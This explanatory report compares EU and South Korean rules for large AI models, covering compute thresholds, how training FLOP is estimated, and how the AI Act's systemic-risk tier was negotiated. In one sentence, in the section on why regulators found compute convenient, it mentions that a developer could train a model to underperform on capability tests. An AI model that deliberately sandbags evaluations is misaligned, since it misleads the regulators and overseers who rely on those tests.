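# Systemic risk from large AI models in EU and Korean law

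## What the two laws regulate and how training compute is measured

In the European Union's AI Act, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the Act places extra duties on the companies that provide those models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not use the term "systemic risk", but it also imposes safety duties for very large AI. Both laws use the amount of arithmetic done in training to help decide which AI these duties cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and Korea's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

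### The two laws

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but its parts apply from different dates. Most of the Act concerns uses of AI. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as AI in border control, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else carries no requirements, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, repeat an early estimate that this would be 85% of AI systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission supervises the providers of these models through its AI Office and gained the power to fine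 them on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the 10^25 figure, as the Commission's amended text of *Article 51* confirms.

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), noting that "Basic Act" would be more literal. Much of the law is industrial policy. In the contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Articles 13 to 26 deal with matters such as start-ups, data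 centers and the supply of AI specialists, while the main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. Those duties cover AI in sensitive fields, "high-performance" AI, and the labeling of AI-generated content, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A presidential decree, the Enforcement Decree, fills in details the Act leaves open, including the figure of 10^26.

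The same ministry (MSIT) administers the Korean law, but in *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, DLA Piper expects the privacy, communications and competition regulators to keep handling AI questions in their own fields. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, MSIT is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life.

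### One model, many systems

Both laws depend on a distinction between a model and a system. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for calculating with them. It is of little use until someone builds it into a product. Suppose a company trains a model and sells access to it. A bank adds a chat window and its own account rules to make a customer-service assistant, a hospital connects the model to its records to make a program that drafts doctors' notes, and other firms use it in hundreds more products. Each product is an AI system, and the model is a component they all share. A recital of the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) states that a model needs further parts, "such as for example a user interface", to become a system.

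The hospital can check how its own program behaves with patients' records, but it cannot retrain the model. A dangerous ability or a flaw in the model will also appear in the bank's product. The AI Act therefore gives one set of duties to the provider of the model and another to the providers of systems.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that official definitions of "AI model" are sparse, and that many of them define a model only by its relation to a system. The AI Act likewise defines an AI system, a general-purpose AI model and a general-purpose AI system in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, but not an AI model as such. Korea attached its compute threshold to systems. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a lawyers' summary, gives the draft wording as an "AI system" whose cumulative training computation reaches 10^26 operations.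 The threshold therefore measures the computation used to train a model, although the duty applies to the system built around it.

### How to count training compute

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts text well. A computer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English averages about four characters. The model predicts the next token, and the computer measures the error and changes every parameter a little to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

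Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The AI Act's definition is slightly wider, covering "any mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a large language model of the standard kind there is a simple estimate:

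training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how the performance of language models improves with size, data and compute. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction (the "forward pass"), the computer performs two operations per parameter, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum. To correct the parameters, the computer then works backward through the model's layers, making two calculations at each one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which shows how to change them. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets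 out the sum for a single layer: each backward calculation takes as many operations as the forward one, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of Korea's. The second example is a real one. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

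6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, gives the same figure, which is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of Korea's.

Training compute depends on the number of tokens as much as on the number of parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Chinese models of under 10 billion parameters that were trained on more than that, at 36 trillion tokens each. The largest Llama 3 model would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

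The estimate holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many developers now prefer a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should use the number of parameters active per token. *UberWeb* includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters gives a training compute of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

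A smaller correction concerns the length of the text that a model handles at once, its context. The formula leaves out the operations needed to compare each token with the others in the context. Kaplan and colleagues showed that these add little as long as the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is well above one twelfth of the context length. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a context of 8,000 tokens would add about 4% to the estimate for this model, and one of 128,000 tokens would add about 65%. The European Commission (2025) adopted the estimate in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, but seems to have misstated the condition. The guidelines compare the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and any model with a billion parameters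 easily meets that condition.

The guidelines offer a second method, based on hardware use. A provider multiplies together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP per second, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, a single H100 would take about 640 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would take a little over three weeks.

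Neither method settles which compute to include in the total. For the 10^25 test, the Commission counts the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. It also excludes the compute used to train an older model whose outputs help train a new one, which is a large exception. It allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30% in either direction. This margin doesn't affect the two worked examples, since neither is within 30% of a threshold.

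### Two traps in the vocabulary

Several English accounts of the Korean rule give the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The mistake appears in an English version of a press release from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although the release's attachment correctly describes a cumulative total. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, repeats the mistake and adds a footnote that defines FLOPs as a measure of speed. The abbreviation is easy to misread because engineers write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. The threshold would be absurd as a speed, because a machine that performed 10^26 operations per second would need about a hundred billion H100 chips at full speed and could repeat the training of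 the largest Llama 3 model in less than half a second.

The phrase "high-impact" also means different things in the two laws. In the AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the term is part of the definition of systemic risk. In Korea, "high-impact AI" means AI systems in certain fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The fields listed in the Korean Act include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, hiring, loan decisions and the grading of schoolchildren. A modest program that screens job applicants can therefore be high-impact AI in Korea without having high-impact capabilities in the EU sense. The closer EU equivalent of high-impact AI is the high-risk system, a category that also depends on the field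 of use.

Korean law calls its counterpart to the EU's most capable models "high-performance AI". Article 32 sets out the duties for it, separately from the rules on high-impact AI in Articles 33 to 35. Lee points out that one system can belong to both categories and would then have to meet both sets of requirements.

EU law names systemic risk as a category and uses training compute to presume which models belong to it. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges it equally capable or influential. Korean law has no such category. Its safety duties under Article 32 apply only to systems that meet a compute threshold, use the most advanced technology and could broadly affect life, safety and basic rights. The largest Llama 3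 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore presumed to fall in the EU's systemic-risk category, but it is below the Korean threshold and so outside Article 32, whatever its capabilities.

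## 2021 to 2023: how the EU moved from regulating uses to regulating large models

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, and its chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition. The European Commission published the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on 21 April 2021. It had no rules for such models and no compute threshold. It aimed to address "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted those uses into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

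The 2021 draft of the AI Act followed the pattern of EU product-safety law, as Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). Under product-safety law, a manufacturer states what its product is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose and is responsible for the result. The draft gave this role to the provider of an AI system. For example, a company selling software to rank job applicants would declare that purpose, find recruitment on the list of high-risk uses and meet the corresponding requirements. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared only in a recital, which stated that they should cooperate with providers "as appropriate". According to Kutterer, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image or text classifiers, and expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications.

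A general-purpose model has no single purpose for its developer to declare. The same model can write a poem, summarize a contract or rank job applicants, and the developer doesn't know which of these a customer will ask for. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that such models fell outside the draft because the product-safety approach could not be applied to them. It adds that a fixed list of uses is too static for models that keep learning new tasks.

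The Council of the EU tried two ways of fitting general-purpose models into rules based on how AI is used. The first left every duty with the company that put a model to a risky use, although that company could not inspect or retrain the model. The second treated a model as high-risk if somebody might use it that way, which would catch almost every general-purpose model, including those that people use only to write poems.

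### The Council's first answers

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament must agree on the text. A different country chairs the Council every six months, and Slovenia held the chair in late 2021. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Slovenian text stated that the Act did not cover general-purpose AI as such. Duties would arise only when someone sold or used such AI for an application that the Act already regulated.

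France took the opposite course in the first half of 2022. Its text defined general-purpose systems broadly, included open-source software, and applied some of the high-risk duties to any such system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Member states discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency built on it, and on 6 December 2022 the governments unanimously adopted the result as their negotiating position. But the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to general-purpose systems, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The Commission would first consult, assess the impact and then specify in secondary legislation how they should apply. Kutterer reads this as a way of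 avoiding a clash between member states whose views were diverging.

The Council's position drew criticism as both too weak and too strong. Kutterer points out that a model provider could escape the requirements altogether by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service. Microsoft (2023), in recommendations to the negotiators, objected that the position could impose the strictest requirements on many systems that posed little risk, and that providers would not know their duties until the Commission had written its rules. Both complaints are fair, and both arise because the Council still derived a provider's duties from uses that other companies would choose.

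OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days before the Council adopted its position. By January 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, the fastest growth of any consumer application until then. The Council had settled its text too early to take account of this, but Parliament was running behind and had not yet settled its own.

### Parliament turns to the models themselves

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. A new Article 28b placed duties on providers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

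Article 28b would have required providers to identify and reduce the harm their models could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment or to democratic institutions. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of models that generate text or images would have had to disclose that the output came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. These duties applied whatever the model's eventual use. They also applied to foundation models of every size, but this scope was narrowed in the autumn.

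Negotiators from the three institutions worked out the final law in meetings known as trilogues. Before the fourth, on 24 October, the Spanish government, which then held the Council presidency, sought a tiered compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for a few. Its note of 17 October to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), named two candidates for the heavier duties, "very capable foundation models" and general-purpose systems "used at scale". These categories reflect two different reasons a model might need supervision: what it can do and how widely people use it. The note also suggested that levies on both groups could pay for the staff of a new supervisory office.

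Parliament's negotiators gave up their demand for uniform rules, and after the October meeting a deal on tiers seemed close. Taylor Wessing notes that the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. But Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) noted that nobody had yet defined the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Parliament thought the criteria too important to delegate and wanted them in the Act. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds and expected to discuss them at a political meeting on 9 November.

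### France, Germany and Italy object

The talks nearly collapsed on 9 November, when Germany, France and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

In a joint paper of 18 November, Germany, France and Italy (2023) located the risk in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which was the logic of the 2021 draft. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish data sheets with information about each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines,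 and companies would face sanctions only after breaking the code repeatedly.

Much of the pressure for this came from two companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building their own foundation models. American developers were far ahead of them in computing power, money, data and staff. The two companies feared that strict rules would slow them down just as they were starting to catch up; Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of 500 million dollars. DigitalEurope, a trade association, argued more generally that the Act "does not have to regulate every new technology", as Kelly reports in *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. It wanted the law to keep its focus on high-risk uses.

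The phrase "un-tested norms" also described a real gap in knowledge. In 2023 there were no settled methods for testing a model for dangerous abilities, and few people were qualified to do it. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research center that supported regulation, published its own compromise proposal on 1 December. It judged that most of the proposal's transparency requirements would cost developers very little, but wrote that it could not confidently estimate the cost of the heavier duties in the upper tier.

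The other side worried mainly about the companies that would build on these models. Some flaws arise during training, and the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* warned that without duties on developers, smaller firms would have to repair flaws they had not caused and sometimes could not fix. The hospital with the note-drafting program in the previous section would be in this position. In principle, it could insist on information and guarantees in its contract with the developer. Stanford CRFM doubted that this would work, because foundation model developers often have the bargaining power to dictate terms, and called it "myopic" to place all burdens on the firms downstream. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed the comparison with ordinary products. Companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the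 model is something they sell in its own right.

European business was divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models because far more of its members would use such models than train them. The competitiveness argument was much stronger against Parliament's June text, which covered every foundation model, than against a law with tiers. Former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid argued that tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". Mistral and Aleph Alpha could expect to start in the lower tier, although a company that hoped to match the American leaders would also expect to leave it eventually.

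### How "systemic risk" became the upper tier

The day after the three governments circulated their paper, the Commission offered a compromise. It dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished between general-purpose AI models and the general-purpose systems built on them. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) quotes the new definition of a model, which is based on its ability to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks", regardless of how the provider releases it. All providers would have to document their models, and those whose models posed a "systemic risk", to be measured at first by computing power, would have further duties. Providers could use codes of practice to show that they complied. The proposal thus combined duties in the law itself, for Parliament, with codes as the means of meeting them, for the three governments. The German AI Association (2023) welcomed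 the search for a compromise. The negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

A day later the Spanish presidency sent the governments a full draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which had the same title as its October note. A model would enter the upper tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", which the draft, like the final Act, defined by comparison with the most advanced models. The draft presumed that a model had these capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. A model would also enter the tier if its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU market, which the draft presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The draft thus kept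 both of the ideas from October, capability and scale of use, and meeting either criterion was enough. It justified the extra duties on the ground that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases them.

Stanford CRFM did not accept these measures. It held that governments should scrutinize models based on their demonstrated effect on society, and suggested counting paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications or queries sent to the model. To make this counting possible, every developer would declare which models its product depended on. The AI Office would choose the threshold later.

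In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) had argued against counting either users or compute. It pointed out that the number of users changes constantly and becomes known only after release. A model with few users could still do great harm if they made decisions in a critical sector, and millions might use another model for trivial tasks. Google preferred to test what a model does, as crash tests do for cars, but conceded that such tests were "not commonly established". Google stood to fall into the upper tier under almost any definition, so it had an interest in a criterion that nobody could yet apply. Its point about timing is still sound, because a model that can help an attacker can do so from the day of its release, before anyone can count its users. Counting users works better for ordinary models whose errors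 spread because so many products contain them.

The last trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators reached agreement on 8 December. According to an early summary on JD Supra, they kept the risk categories for AI systems and added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. Kutterer, working from a leaked Spanish text of 7 December, reports that the negotiators had discussed compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations and chose 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the presidency's draft from the week before. The number of business users was no longer a separate trigger but one of several factors the Commission could weigh when designating a model. The duty to evaluate models, which the November draft had imposed on all providers, now applied only in the upper tier, which spared smaller developers a good deal of work. The codes of practice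 stayed in the text.

The AI Act's rules for large models took much of their structure from two recent EU laws on the digital economy. The Digital Services Act imposes basic duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on very large platforms, which must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. The Digital Markets Act lets a company contest its designation as a "gatekeeper", and the AI Act gives model providers a similar right.

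It is debatable whether the result was still a law about risk. Google had called tiers for the underlying technology "a radical departure" from the original approach. Kutterer argues that systemic risks are by nature not tied to one use, so a new category for them extends the approach without abandoning it. She is right about the purpose of the rules, but Google's description fits how they work, since a provider can enter the upper tier through the size of a training run, before anyone has used the model. Kutterer also has doubts about the new category, because it covers only risks "specific to" the most capable models, yet most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, its leading model at the time, had already appeared in smaller predecessors.

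## Why lawmakers chose training compute as the trigger

The AI Act's upper tier needed a test that would work before anyone had used a model. Training compute suited this because researchers had found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, and because a company can work out the figure in advance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is convenient to regulate, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends its use as a legal threshold. Both appeared after the American and European figures had been written, so they defend the choice more than they record how lawmakers made it. Several of Sastry's co-authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies the thresholds would cover.

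### Scaling laws

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3, the negative natural logarithm of 0.1. At 20%, the loss is about 1.6.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as model size, training data or compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form:

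loss = L + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, L is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the loss above L. The results lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

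Scaling up brings steady but small returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size as about 0.076. A model with ten times as many parameters, and enough text to train on, would therefore have about 16% lower loss. If the smaller model typically gave the right token a probability of 10%, the larger one would give it about 14%.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected this. They trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. To test this rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with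 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was more than seven points above Gopher's score.

A law that counted parameters would have ranked Gopher far above Chinchilla, although Chinchilla was the better model. Counting compute ranks the two equally, which is more accurate but still misses the improvement from Chinchilla's better training method.

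Developers had been scaling up their models for years, expecting them to become more capable. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more. In 2023 it was therefore reasonable to expect the most capable models to be among those trained with the most compute. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to past experiments, and different experiments give different slopes. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

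### From lower loss to greater danger

A lower loss means only that a model predicts text better. The legal argument also requires that models with a lower loss can do more, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

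Loss predicts capabilities fairly well on average, as Chinchilla's results suggest, but it is unreliable for any single task. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on a particular task can improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. For example, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Others answer that success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. A regulator has reason to side with the second group, since a cyberattack can fail because of a mistake at its last step. On some tasks, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones, although for some of these the usual relationship returned with further scaling.

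The link from capabilities to risk is weaker still. A more capable model can help with more dangerous misuse, and people will rely on it more widely, so its failures matter more. But a more accurate and robust model also makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Heim and Koessler write that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, so two models with identical abilities could pose quite different risks five years apart. These circumstances include whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, how many people want to use it for harm, and how well institutions cope with an emergency.

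The AI Act's compute threshold creates a presumption only about a model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act then connects capabilities to risk, stating that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". Lawmakers chose to make this connection, and no scaling law supports it.

### Why regulators found compute convenient

Training compute is a crude guide to a model's capabilities, but in 2023 capabilities were hard to measure directly. Heim and Koessler date the first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities to that year. Small changes in a question's wording could greatly change a model's answers, and testers could not easily prove that a model lacked an ability. A company could also choose favorable tests or train its model to underperform on them. Training compute, by contrast, is a single number that a provider can calculate with little effort.

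Timing matters at least as much. User numbers are unknown before release, as Google had pointed out, and evaluators need a model to test. A developer knows its approximate training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* uses this point to explain why providers can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Knowing early lets a company protect the model against theft while it is still in training. According to a recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, which would be too late for some of the harms that worried lawmakers.

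Compute is also difficult to reduce without making the model worse. A developer that uses the same methods with less compute gets a less capable model, whereas it can prune parameters from a finished model with little loss of ability. Better training methods do let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish this "natural progress" from evasion, which is fair to developers, but in either case the regulator faces a capable model below the threshold.

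A high compute threshold had a political advantage, because the cost of reaching it spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, and leave out staff and all computing outside the main training run. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) starts from almost the same figures and adds 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $10 million and $104 million. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which develops Claude. The European Commission puts the cost of reaching 10^25 higher, at tens of millions of euros. Even at the lowest estimate, the threshold would spare university groups and most start-ups, though not necessarily a well-funded one such as Aleph Alpha.

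This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, after seven years a run of 10^26 operations would cost what a run of 10^25 cost at the start.

Finally, outsiders can check a developer's claim about how much compute it used. Sastry and colleagues point out that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Outside China, most developers rent these chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without looking at the customer's data or the design of its model. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* adds that independent groups such as Epoch AI can estimate training compute from public information,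 which gives regulators a figure to compare with the developer's. But regulators can't tell what a data center's owner is training there without the owner's records, and collecting those records raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that sets aside the great majority of models and marks the rest for a closer look. They do not conclude that the models with the most compute are the most dangerous. Developers would test the remaining models and assess their risks, and the results would determine which safeguards each one needed. A company might have to take a few precautions as soon as its model crossed the threshold, such as protecting the model from theft, but it could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

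Their reasoning is that the more burdensome a rule is, the better the measure that triggers it should be. A crude measure can justify a duty to notify the regulator or run tests, because a mistake does little harm, but not an expensive and permanent restriction. Other fields of law already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise identifies very large platforms by a simple count of monthly users, with a threshold of 45 million.

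Training compute is an unsuitable filter for many other problems with AI. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. They think the US order and the AI Act mostly used compute as they recommend. Their one reservation about the AI Act is that crossing its threshold also triggers a duty to reduce systemic risks. They think this duty is consistent with using compute as a filter only if the detailed rules make the required measures depend on test results.

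Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, rejected the thresholds more broadly. In a July 2024 paper quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, she found "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that compute should be used as a filter, not as a measure of risk. This answers her claim that compute measures risk badly, since a filter can be crude. It works less well against her other complaint, that thresholds quickly become obsolete, because a filter fails if dangerous models pass under it. ABC News also quotes Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, who thought this was already beginning to happen as developers did more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life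 Institute, which campaigned for such laws, agreed that the thresholds were inexact but thought that was a poor reason to do nothing.

A disagreement over what to count shows that the compute filter depends on current training practice. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the main training run, whereas the AI Act also counts later training, such as fine-tuning. In 2024 this made little difference to the total, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But fine-tuning and other methods used after pre-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for such future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also expected pre-training to remain decisive.

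Laid out in steps, the argument for a compute threshold combines claims about the world with choices about law:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows. **This can change**, because developers may find ways to improve models that depend less on large training runs.
2. Models with a lower loss are generally more capable. **This can change** if methods other than pre-training come to account for more of a model's ability.
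3. More capable models can do more large-scale harm. **This can change** as defenses, attackers and institutions change.
4. The law should identify such models before their release, by a test that a provider can apply and a regulator can check. This is a choice about what regulation is for.
5. Compute passes that test, and no better measure does. The second half **can change** as methods of evaluating models mature.
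6. Only companies with large budgets reach the threshold. **This can change** as computing gets cheaper.
7. Crossing the threshold mainly leads to closer scrutiny, so mistakes are tolerable. This depends on what duties lawmakers attach to it.

If these premises hold, compute is a sensible first filter. But none of them determines where the threshold should be, and the changes in the first six do not all favor moving it the same way. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same compute produces a more capable model. They are also a reason to raise it, since more small developers can train capable models and would fall under the rules. Evidence that the covered models are harmless would also support raising it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts were still divided over the role of compute thresholds. A later section examines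 how well the factual premises have held up since 2024.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The higher figure, 10^26 operations, came first, in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) calls the order's threshold the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Companies had to notify the US government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than that many operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

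Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached the order's general threshold of 10^26, and that the government had designed the figure for future models. One biological model already seemed to exceed the lower threshold. State senator Scott Wiener gave a similar reason for using 10^26 in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He said the bill could leave out existing models because developers had already tested them for highly hazardous abilities. The governor vetoed that bill, but California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also uses 10^26.

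The Spanish presidency's draft of the EU law set the same 10^26 threshold as the American order a month earlier. The December deal lowered it to 10^25, and the Commission explained little at the time about why. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* reports that officials said at a briefing that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but had not written the rules "with certain companies in mind". They left companies to work out whether their models were covered.

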